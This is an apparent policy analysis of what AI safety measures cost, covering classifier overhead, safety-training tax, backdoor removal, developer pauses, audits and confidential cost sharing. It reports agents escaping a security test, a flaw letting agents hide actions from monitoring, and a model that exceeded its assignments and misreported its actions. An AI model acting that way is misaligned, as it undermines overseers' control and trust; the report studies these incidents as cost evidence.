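Filtering is the safety measure with the best-documented cost, because developers can measure that cost on ordinary traffic. Anthropic has published cost figures for two generations of misuse classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

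*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of these classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers measured refusals on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude's free and paying users, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. They estimated the added compute from a sample of real queries, using an estimated price for each piece of text going in and out. They assumed efficient engineering, such as storing text that the classifier would otherwise process again. They had already saved money by building the classifiers on a smaller model.

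*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less compute. A probe reads the signals Claude produces internally while answering, which adds little compute because Claude has already produced them. The probe sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the full check adds 40 percent to the compute for a request and the probe sends on 2 percent of requests, the average overhead is 0.8 percent plus the compute for the probe. Anthropic puts the actual overhead at roughly 1 percent and the refusal rate on harmless queries at 0.05 percent in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

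Anthropic measured the refusal rate on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but estimated the compute for traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0. The comparison with the first generation is inexact, since 0.38 was the increase over an unfiltered model in a sample and 0.05 is a rate in actual use. The 40-fold saving in the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to an intermediate design that used more compute than the 2025 system. Compared with the 2025 system, the saving is about 24-fold.

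Even so, these differences can't explain such a large fall in cost. If the new filters had screened all of Anthropic's paying traffic in the first half of 2026 at 1 percent, they would have accounted for about $24 million of the $2.38 billion bill. The old ones would have added about $560 million. Of every ten million harmless requests, the new system would refuse 5,000 and the old one 38,000. But the refusal rate doesn't measure what those refusals cost. A filter against biological weapons presumably stops mostly people who work on biology, and a drug company that can't get an answer may take its whole contract elsewhere.

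Monitoring AI agents currently takes much more compute. In August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent of compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure presumably applies to the compute used for monitored work, not to all of the company's compute. If monitored work used a quarter of a developer's compute, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. OpenAI built the system in a hurry after a security incident, so its overhead may fall, as that of Anthropic's filters did. If it does, a treaty that fixed payments at the 2026 level would overpay within a year or two.

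### What safety training takes away

Safety training changes the model itself, and the main worry is that it makes the model worse at other things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the resulting safety tax as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on tests of general ability. A model that scored 74 before safety training and 71 afterwards has paid a tax of three points. Part of the loss arises because safety training adjusts some of the same internal settings that earlier training used to store other skills. Sun and colleagues reduce it by removing from each training step the component that would most disturb those skills. Their headline gains, such as a rise from 34 to 43 percent on one small open model, average safety scores together with general ones, so they don't isolate the tax.

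The definition leaves out how safe the model became, which matters a lot for a treaty. Suppose two developers could each train a model to either of two levels of safety, at these invented costs.

| | Harmful answers cut to 10 percent | Harmful answers cut to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's tax | 2 points | 9 points |
| Developer B's tax | 1 point | 5 points |

If A stops at 10 percent and B continues to 1 percent, A reports a tax of two points and B a tax of five. B's method appears to sacrifice more capability, although it sacrifices less at both levels. Taxes are comparable only at equal safety, so *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed target. The target also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything would pass.

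The tax can be negative. In earlier research that Canale reviews, training on human feedback made models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worse at general tasks, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. A developer of one of those larger models would have done the training anyway, so the training has no incremental cost.

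In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report one of the better-controlled measurements. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with about 1 percent of the training text made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. The share of test questions on which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45 to 9 percent. On questions for which they had written no documents, it fell from 40 to 6 percent. Average performance on seven tests of general ability dropped by at most four percentage points.

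Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour, each run costs about $50,000. The extra documents account for about $500 of that, not counting the cost of writing them. The four points would matter far more to a company selling the model. Tice and colleagues also found that most of the benefit comes from adding the documents during the last tenth of training, so a developer could apply the method to a model it has nearly finished. But their test offers only two answers per question, and a model may choose the right one without behaving that way on real tasks.

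### Whether larger models cost more to make safe

A treaty would have to price safety training for models that don't exist yet. Canale treats the effort needed to reach a fixed target as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the size of the model, a sets the overall level, and α determines how fast the effort grows. If the budget for training grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share.

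The first estimate reuses public data on eight sizes of a small open model, Pythia, which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Most of the sizes had well under a billion parameters. Canale calculated the compute each size needed to keep attacks on its spam detection from succeeding more than 10 percent of the time, while losing no more than two points of accuracy. That compute grew with model size raised to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. The 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which corresponds to 2.6 to 6 times as much compute.

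For the second set, Canale trained the Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) until they met one target for truthful answers and another for answers about seeking power, money or survival.

| Target | α | Effort for a model ten times larger | Change in share of a proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks on spam detection | 0.60 | 4.0 times | Falls by 60 percent |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times | Falls by 70 percent |
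| Truthfulness | −0.05 | 0.9 times | Falls by 91 percent |

This appears to favor large developers, but the truthfulness result is weaker evidence than it seems because the largest Qwen model needed almost no correction. It gave false answers 12 percent of the time before any correction, compared with 53 percent for the smallest, and the target was 10 percent. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became inconclusive.

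The exponents also rise with model size. For models with at least seven billion parameters, Canale estimates exponents of 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. For the largest models, the estimates are close to 1 but very uncertain, so safety may take a constant share of the budget there. A replication on a second family of models gave results in the same direction as the original, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

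Forecasts based on small models should be expected to be too low, because a correction that takes little effort at small scale can grow faster than the rest. Suppose a developer makes two corrections. At today's model size, the first takes 99 units of effort and grows as model size to the power 0.5, while the second takes one unit and grows as model size to the power 1.2. Together they take 100 units and appear to grow with an exponent of about 0.51. Extrapolating with that exponent to a model a thousand times larger gives about 3,300 units. The true total is about 7,100, and the second correction accounts for more than half of it.

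The cost of removing hidden behaviour is even harder to estimate. Canale planted a response in five models that a secret trigger would set off. When the safety trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour from models of every size tested. When the trainer didn't know it, more than 4,000 examples removed the behaviour from only one of the five. Developers of frontier models often wouldn't know the trigger, and the experiment doesn't establish how many examples they would need. An artificial backdoor also may not resemble a fault that arises by itself.

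Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The work is a preprint by one researcher, who registered the main analyses before seeing the results. Anyone using 0.60 in a treaty model should treat it as the exponent for one method of training spam detectors. With a weaker training method, no Pythia model reached the target.

### The users who pay

Developers' accounts leave out the helpfulness that users lose to safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter compared four open models with versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), in English and five other languages. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost as how often the modified version won.

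| Model | Average safety cost in other languages, minus English | After matching answers by length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safeguards consistently cause people to lose more helpful answers when they use languages other than English, but their results show this clearly for only two of the four models. Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern. They attribute this to safeguards that often fail to engage outside English, so those users keep more helpful answers but get less protection. This is another case of unequal safety, since Qwen3's smaller loss in Korean or Thai partly reflects weaker protection in those languages.

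In a check on Chinese, Korean and Thai answers from the other three models, the safety-trained version won 58.7 percent of the judge's helpfulness comparisons, where 50 percent would mean that neither version was better. Removing the safeguard may have damaged the altered models slightly, or safety training may have improved the originals in other ways. Either way, the difference between languages is better evidence than the size of the cost in any one of them.

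The difference should still interest governments, because a treaty requiring more safety training like Gemma-3's could harm Korean users more than Americans, while an American company reported the expense. A side payment to the developer would not compensate the Korean users. Gemma-3's gap is only slightly larger for Thai (21.1 points) than for Chinese (16.1), so plentiful training text in a language doesn't seem to protect its speakers much.

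### Testing and security

Developers disclose much less about the cost of testing models and protecting them. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's second set of filters, over 198,000 attempts. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that labour would cost about $255,000 for one safeguard. A full set of tests before release would also need experts in several fields, long runs by AI agents and access to the model for outsiders. No developer appears to have published a total.

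The price of a test is in any case a poor guide to what a testing rule costs, because a model can fail. The expected cost is

T + p · D

where T is the price of the test, p the chance that the result blocks a release, and D the loss if it does. If a test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of causing a delay that costs $500 million, the expected cost is $51 million, nearly all of it from the delay. A developer that would have held back an unsafe model anyway should leave out the second term.

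Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, has no public price either. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which tightened security around its research in summer 2026 and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The changes went well beyond protection against theft and included stronger isolation for code written by models, tighter limits on network access, fewer standing permissions for staff and systems, and continuous security testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A developer could spend heavily on these measures to contain its own agents and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

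Spending on security also doesn't show what level of security a developer has reached. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Estimating the cost function K(s) requires both the amount spent and an independent estimate of s, and outsiders currently have neither.

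Security costs also depend less on a developer's size than filtering costs do. If a secure data centre costs an extra $50 million a year, that is 10 percent of a $500 million compute budget and 0.5 percent of a $10 billion one. A uniform security rule would therefore take the largest share of the budget from the smallest developers it covers, unless they could rent space in a facility someone else had secured.

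### The price of waiting

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first substantial record of frontier developers stopping work for safety comes from the following months.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Resumed case by case from July, with some still paused in late August |
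| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after an agent gained limited internet access on 20 September | At most 11 days, until 1 October |
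| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with no new date |

Details of the first stoppage come from Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and the wording of the second and third comes from a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause, but by the end of the month it had announced the measures in the table.

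Each of these was only a partial halt. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued while the largest run was on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Some safety research also stopped, since it often needs the same models and risky tools. OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved projects to more secure systems.

Unused hardware is the easiest cost of a pause to estimate. If a pause idles 50,000 chips for two weeks at $2.50 per chip per hour, it wastes $42 million. If the developer finds other work for 40,000 of them, it wastes $8.4 million. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips its pauses affected or what it did with them, so outsiders cannot calculate even this cost.

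Lost revenue is probably larger and much harder to estimate. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, or $1.9 billion every two weeks. Customers kept paying during the two-week pause in August, so that figure does not measure what the pause cost. A pause in training reduces revenue only if it delays a later product, and the delay can be shorter or longer than the pause. There may be no delay if the model would have waited for outside testers anyway, but the delay may exceed the pause if engineers have to restart a complicated run.

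The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a clearer case. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but that in internal tests it exceeded the limits of its assignments and didn't always report its actions accurately. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

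By the end of November OpenAI's revenue was about $12 billion a year below its target. That shortfall isn't a good estimate of what the absence of GPT-6.1 cost the company. NDTV Profit links it largely to the disappointing debut of a later model, GPT-6.2, and revenue could have stagnated even if GPT-6.1 had appeared on time. The amount spent on training GPT-6.1 isn't a good estimate either, because OpenAI had spent that money before the tests and some of the work may have gone into the next model.

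The baseline is as uncertain here as it was for Anthropic's delay of Mythos. An assistant that acts outside its instructions and misreports what it did is a defective product, and a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also have withheld it to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI had also just come under intense public scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, so its decision in September may not show what it would do under less scrutiny.

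Some loss to rivals is likely, but these pauses reveal little about what a joint pause would cost, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's overlapped only partly and other developers kept going. To estimate the cost of the delay, an auditor would need each company's release schedule before and after the pause, its use of the affected chips, and its sales forecasts with and without the new model, though the forecasts would still be guesses.

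### Europe's compliance estimates

Cost estimates based on the same unit costs can produce very different totals, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. For the 2021 draft, the European Commission paid for a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The study estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, would add up to about 17 percent of a system's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, used the study's figures to estimate that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent.

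CEPS replied that this greatly exaggerated the burden. The expensive duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority. The 17 percent figure applied to a company that did none of the required work already, but many companies keep records and test their products even when no law requires it.

These two objections can greatly change a total. If an industry spends €100 billion on AI, applying 17 percent to all of it gives €17 billion. If a tenth of the systems are high-risk, the cost falls to €1.7 billion, and if companies already do half the work, the incremental cost is €850 million. The total is now 95 percent lower, though each task costs the same as before. CEPS was defending its own study, but its point about the baseline is right. The Center for Data Innovation had a better argument about scope, because nobody could be sure in 2021 how many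 systems regulators would treat as high-risk.

The argument came up again when the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had claimed that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to rules on data and cybersecurity, so the AI amendments account for only part of it. Postponing a duty also saves less than abolishing it, because companies will still face most of the expense later. If the original estimates of compliance costs were too high, the claimed savings will be too high as well.

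Negotiators can learn little about frontier developers' costs from any of these totals. The 2021 study estimated the cost of rules for particular uses of AI, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. A frontier agreement would also cover few enough companies to estimate each one's costs separately, if they were willing to supply the figures.

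## Comparing confidential company data

Employers in Boston objected to sharing their payrolls much as AI developers would object to opening their accounts. In 2013 the mayor set up a task force on women in the workforce, and local companies promised to help measure the gender pay gap, but their lawyers then refused to let the data leave the company. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity et al., 2024) reports that outside organisations were also unwilling to collect the data because they feared lawsuits. Computer scientists at Boston University got around the problem with *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures.

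Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* reports that 69 companies with 112,600 employees took part in the first published study, which found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The 2017 round covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees. The method is still in use. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied 125,000 employee records for 2025, and that the gap before performance pay had narrowed to 12 cents from 21 cents in 2023.

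Frontier developers could add up their safety costs in the same way, though none appears to have tried.

### Adding up numbers nobody reveals

Suppose developers A, B and C have safety costs of $600 million, $1.2 billion and $300 million. Each randomly splits its cost into three parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
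|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost | 9 | −5 | 2 | 6 |
| B's cost | −4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| C's cost | 8 | 1 | −6 | 3 |
| Published sum | 13 | 3 | 5 | 21 |

Each developer adds the parts it holds and publishes the result. A adds 9, −4 and 8 and publishes 13, B publishes 3, and C publishes 5. These add up to 21, the sum of the original costs. A has seen only one part of B's cost, −4, which B chose at random, so it could be part of almost any cost.

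Small random numbers still reveal a little about the cost. Real systems therefore use a fixed range of numbers that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a range of 0 to 99, A could split its 6 into 71, 80 and 55. These add up to 206, and subtracting 100 twice leaves 6. Each part is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the cost, so a single part reveals nothing about it.

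The range of numbers the system accepts has to extend beyond any number the parties might enter. In 2018, nine companies used a version of the Boston system to add up their dealings with local minority-owned businesses, and one had a figure above the limit of about 4.3 billion. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* how they enlarged the range partway through without seeing anyone's data, though they did learn that the company's figure exceeded the limit. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, entered in dollars, would also have exceeded the original limit.

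Dozens of employers can't easily exchange parts, so the Boston system gives most of the work to two operators. Each company adds a huge random number to its total. It sends the disguised total to the university and the random number to an independent third party, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains. If A, B and C choose the random numbers 40, 75 and 20, the university receives 46, 87 and 23, which add up to 156. The third party reports only the sum of the random numbers, 135, and the university subtracts it to get the companies' combined total, 21.

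If the two operators combined their data, they could work out every company's figure. Himmelsbach and colleagues say this risk is acceptable in Boston because both operators depend on their reputations and would be legally liable. An AI agreement could appoint one American and one Chinese operator. Neither operator could then read the other country's figures without helping to expose those of its own country.

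### How much a total gives away

A knows its own cost is 6, so it can work out that B and C spend 15 between them. If A and B share their costs, they can subtract their combined 18 from the published total of 21 and find that C spends 3. Better encryption would not prevent this, because they need only the total and their own numbers. In Boston, a company would have had to conspire with dozens of others to expose one payroll, but in a group of four developers, any three could work out the fourth's cost.

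They may not need to conspire. If A can tell from B's accounts that B spends between 11 and 13, A can work out that C spends between 2 and 4. Repeating the exercise also leaks information. If C drops out the next year and the others' costs stay the same, the total falls to 18 and everyone learns C's cost.

A total is also of limited use to negotiators. The Boston council wanted to know about the city as a whole, but negotiators of a treaty that shares out costs need to know which developers bear more than others. Boston's employers also receive a private ranking against the other participants, but if A learned that it ranked second of three, it could work out that one rival spends more than 9 and the other less than 6, which is more than either would want to reveal.

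The Boston University team has also built software called JIFF that can run any calculation on hidden inputs. Developers could in principle enter their costs into a shared model and publish only the resulting side payments. But if a payment equals a developer's incremental cost, anyone who sees the payment learns that cost. The parties could instead calculate something less specific, such as whether the highest cost is more than twice the lowest. They would then learn whether equal rules burden developers very unequally, but not whom to compensate or by how much.

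### False numbers stay hidden too

Secure computation hides the inputs but doesn't check whether they are true. If B enters 20 instead of 12, the total rises to 29 and nobody can tell that anyone exaggerated, let alone who. Honest mistakes are also hard to fix. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible. A Boston employer can correct its data while the session is open, usually for two weeks, but only if it notices the mistake itself.

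Boston's employers had little to gain by lying, because no payment or rule depended on any one company's figure. AI developers would have much more at stake. The closest evidence on how inaccurate cost figures are in such cases comes from comparisons of regulators' advance estimates of a rule's cost with its actual cost.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares forecast and actual costs for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. It counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's stated error bounds or within 25 percent of the forecast.

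| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or risk reduced | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The abstract reports six rules whose total cost was underestimated, but the paper's results show two. The journal version (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) also supports the conventional view on total costs, and later surveys have mostly found that forecasts overestimate costs.

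These were the regulators' own forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. Industry supplied most of the underlying data, but several of the errors had nothing to do with lying. Regulators usually ignored technical progress. For example, they expected scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur from exhaust gas, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. Some industries spent less than expected because they had not fully complied, as happened with a 1976 safety standard for coke ovens. The two main federal agencies overestimated unit costs for six rules and underestimated them for another six, which shows little sign of systematic bias.

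The coke oven case is a warning for AI. If a testing rule costs half as much as forecast, the tests may have become cheaper, or developers may be running only half of the required tests.

There is less direct evidence about companies' claims. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the US Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of spending on pollution control ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They also cite the best-known case, in which industry put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide as high as $1,500 a ton and permits later traded at about $150. Part of that fall came from railway deregulation, which industry could reasonably have failed to predict, so the gap doesn't show that industry exaggerated tenfold.

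An honest cost estimate can also look false later if the rule is delayed. Companies protest that they can't afford the rule, the government postpones it, and engineers use the extra time to find a cheaper method. The original estimate might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

### Which way a developer would lie

*Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a review submitted to the White House budget office, lists two problems that would also apply to AI: outsiders can't check confidential data, and companies that report their own costs have an incentive to overstate them. A developer that reports a high cost may get a weaker rule, a later deadline or more compensation.

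In other situations, people gain by understating costs instead. Government building projects usually cost more than their sponsors forecast, because both the sponsor and the builder want approval. In eight American cities, local officials grossly underestimated what new rail lines would cost and overestimated how many people would ride them. A developer that wants to look responsible has a similar motive to tell governments and customers that its safeguards are cheap and barely affect the product. It then seems to have safety under control and avoids questions about what it might cut when money is short.

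A company may even want a costly rule if the rule would cost its rivals more. Du Pont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. For the same reason, a frontier developer that already has strong security could understate the cost of a security rule.

| What the figure will decide | Misstatement that pays |
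|---|---|
| How strict a rule is | Overstate the cost of complying |
| How much compensation a developer gets | Overstate the cost of complying and understate the baseline |
| Whether governments and customers trust the developer | Understate the burden of its safeguards |
| Whether a rule that hurts rivals more is adopted | Understate the cost of complying |

The choice of policy can also reverse the incentive. Suppose a regulator charges a fee for each unit of pollution, set just high enough to reach a target. Companies will say that cutting pollution is cheap, so that the regulator sets a low fee. If the regulator issues tradable permits instead, they will say that cutting pollution is expensive, so that it issues more permits. The economist Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that combining fees and permits can cancel the two incentives, so that companies do best by telling the truth.

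Negotiators could try something similar by basing both B's compensation and its required spending on the cost it claims. If B claims a cost of 20, it would receive more compensation but would also have to show auditors that it spent 20. B could still relabel capability work as safety work to reach that total, so the auditors would have to examine the individual projects too.

Companies sometimes overstate their expected costs to protect themselves in case a rule proves harder to meet than expected. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends giving companies flexibility in how they comply and notes that some regulations have escape hatches for unexpectedly high costs. A developer with such protection has less reason to exaggerate its costs at the start, though it may exaggerate them later to use the escape hatch.

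### Outsiders inside the companies

Someone therefore has to check the figures inside the companies that produce them. Outsiders can use a cost model, like MIT's for seabed mining, to detect a greatly inflated price for guards or chips, but not a false account of how a company used its staff. In 2026, frontier developers began giving outsiders the kind of access such checks would require, but for finding dangers rather than checking costs.

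Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access to confidential information. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

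Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that companies that do significant other business with a developer should not take on this role. The objection is stronger for cost figures, because an auditor that sells services to a developer would be checking some of its own invoices.

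Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That minimum averages $200 million a year each, which is probably less than Anthropic already spends on compute alone for its safety research. If the pledge covers existing research, Anthropic could meet it without spending more.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but in October it was still finalising contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an auditor that a safety budget is inflated.

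The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies in less detail. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company commits to four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

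Under the accord, auditors judge whether the controls work as intended. They do not have to record what the controls cost, and each might define a safety measure differently, so six competent audits could still leave negotiators with nothing to compare. All six signatories are also American.

Governments can instead require companies to report in confidence. Massachusetts now requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data. It has chosen Boston University's platform for this and will publish only aggregate results. So far, AI laws have required confidential reports mainly about risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including the compute and energy used in training. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their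 internal use of models. Neither law requires a breakdown of safety costs.

| Arrangement | Who sees a company's own data | What others see | Are safety costs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computation | Nobody outside the company | The agreed result | Only if the parties choose to enter them |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees, with some exclusions | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Not mentioned |
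| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic approves | Not mentioned |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Reports to a committee of the board | Not mentioned |
| EU and Californian law | Officials | What the law lets them publish | No, though the EU documents include training compute |

METR's employees may come across cost data in the systems they use. For example, they could compare Anthropic's figure for the share of its research compute that goes to safety, 6 percent, with the company's records of what ran on its chips. An agreement on costs would need to make such comparisons part of their job, and they would probably need help from accountants.

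### Costs that competitors may not share

Competition law limits what developers can tell one another. In the United States and the European Union, rivals that exchange current cost data can break the law if the exchange helps them coordinate prices or output. In 1996, American authorities issued guidance for health care that companies in other industries also came to rely on. It treated a cost survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic.

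The three developers in the example would fail this test on two counts, because there are fewer than five of them and B accounts for 57 percent of the total. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so even a larger group could no longer rely on it.

Encryption does not remove the legal problem if rivals can still work out one another's costs from the result. A treaty could avoid most of this problem by requiring each company to report to a public body instead of its competitors. Companies that meet under the White House Accord can also compare testing methods without discussing what they spend.

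### When openness is itself a danger

States also have a security reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that proves compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

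A detailed cost report could reveal an AI developer's security weaknesses. Suppose a developer reports that it spent $200 million securing one data centre and $5 million securing another. A treaty body needs figures like these to check the total, but a foreign intelligence service would learn from them which data centre to attack first. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related difficulty with technology that has both civilian and military uses, because states want to restrain military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. An inspector who examined a developer's computing records to verify its safety budget might also learn about its commercial products and military contracts.

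Secure computation reduces how much data leaves a company, but whoever checks the inputs still has to see them. Anthropic doesn't share the architecture of its models even with METR, an American nonprofit it chose itself. It would presumably show a Chinese inspector far less, and Chinese developers would treat an American inspector the same way.

Each country's auditors could check that country's developers, certify their figures and enter them into a joint computation. Each government would then have to trust auditors its rival appointed. This may be tolerable for sharing costs, because a government deceived about another country's expenses loses some money. When governments are verifying a pause in AI development, a similar deception could compromise a government's security.

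## Pollution and electricity use from data centres

Pollution from data centres is easier to check than a developer's safety spending, because much of the evidence lies outside the company. Utilities meter electricity, large American power plants report their emissions, and satellites photograph new buildings. Pollution also resembles acid rain more than the other compute-related harms do, because chips use electricity, power plants burn fuel to supply it, and the emissions warm the climate or make people ill. Economists put a price on the damage. Scientists understand the physical steps fairly well, but estimating several of them involves choices that can change the result by a factor of two or more.

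### From chips to electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. Its update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, which would be about 3 percent of world electricity demand. In 2025, consumption rose 17 percent across all data centres and 50 percent at AI-focused ones. The agency's latest annual outlook projects a total of 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI centres responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

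The IEA has to estimate much of this because companies disclose little. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the agency used data on shipments of AI servers and satellite images of 93 large AI sites. A treaty body could do the same without anyone's permission, but images of a building don't show how heavily the chips inside are used.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, estimates the yearly consumption of each of about 2,800 American sites as

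electricity = equipment power × PUE × 8,760 hours × load factor

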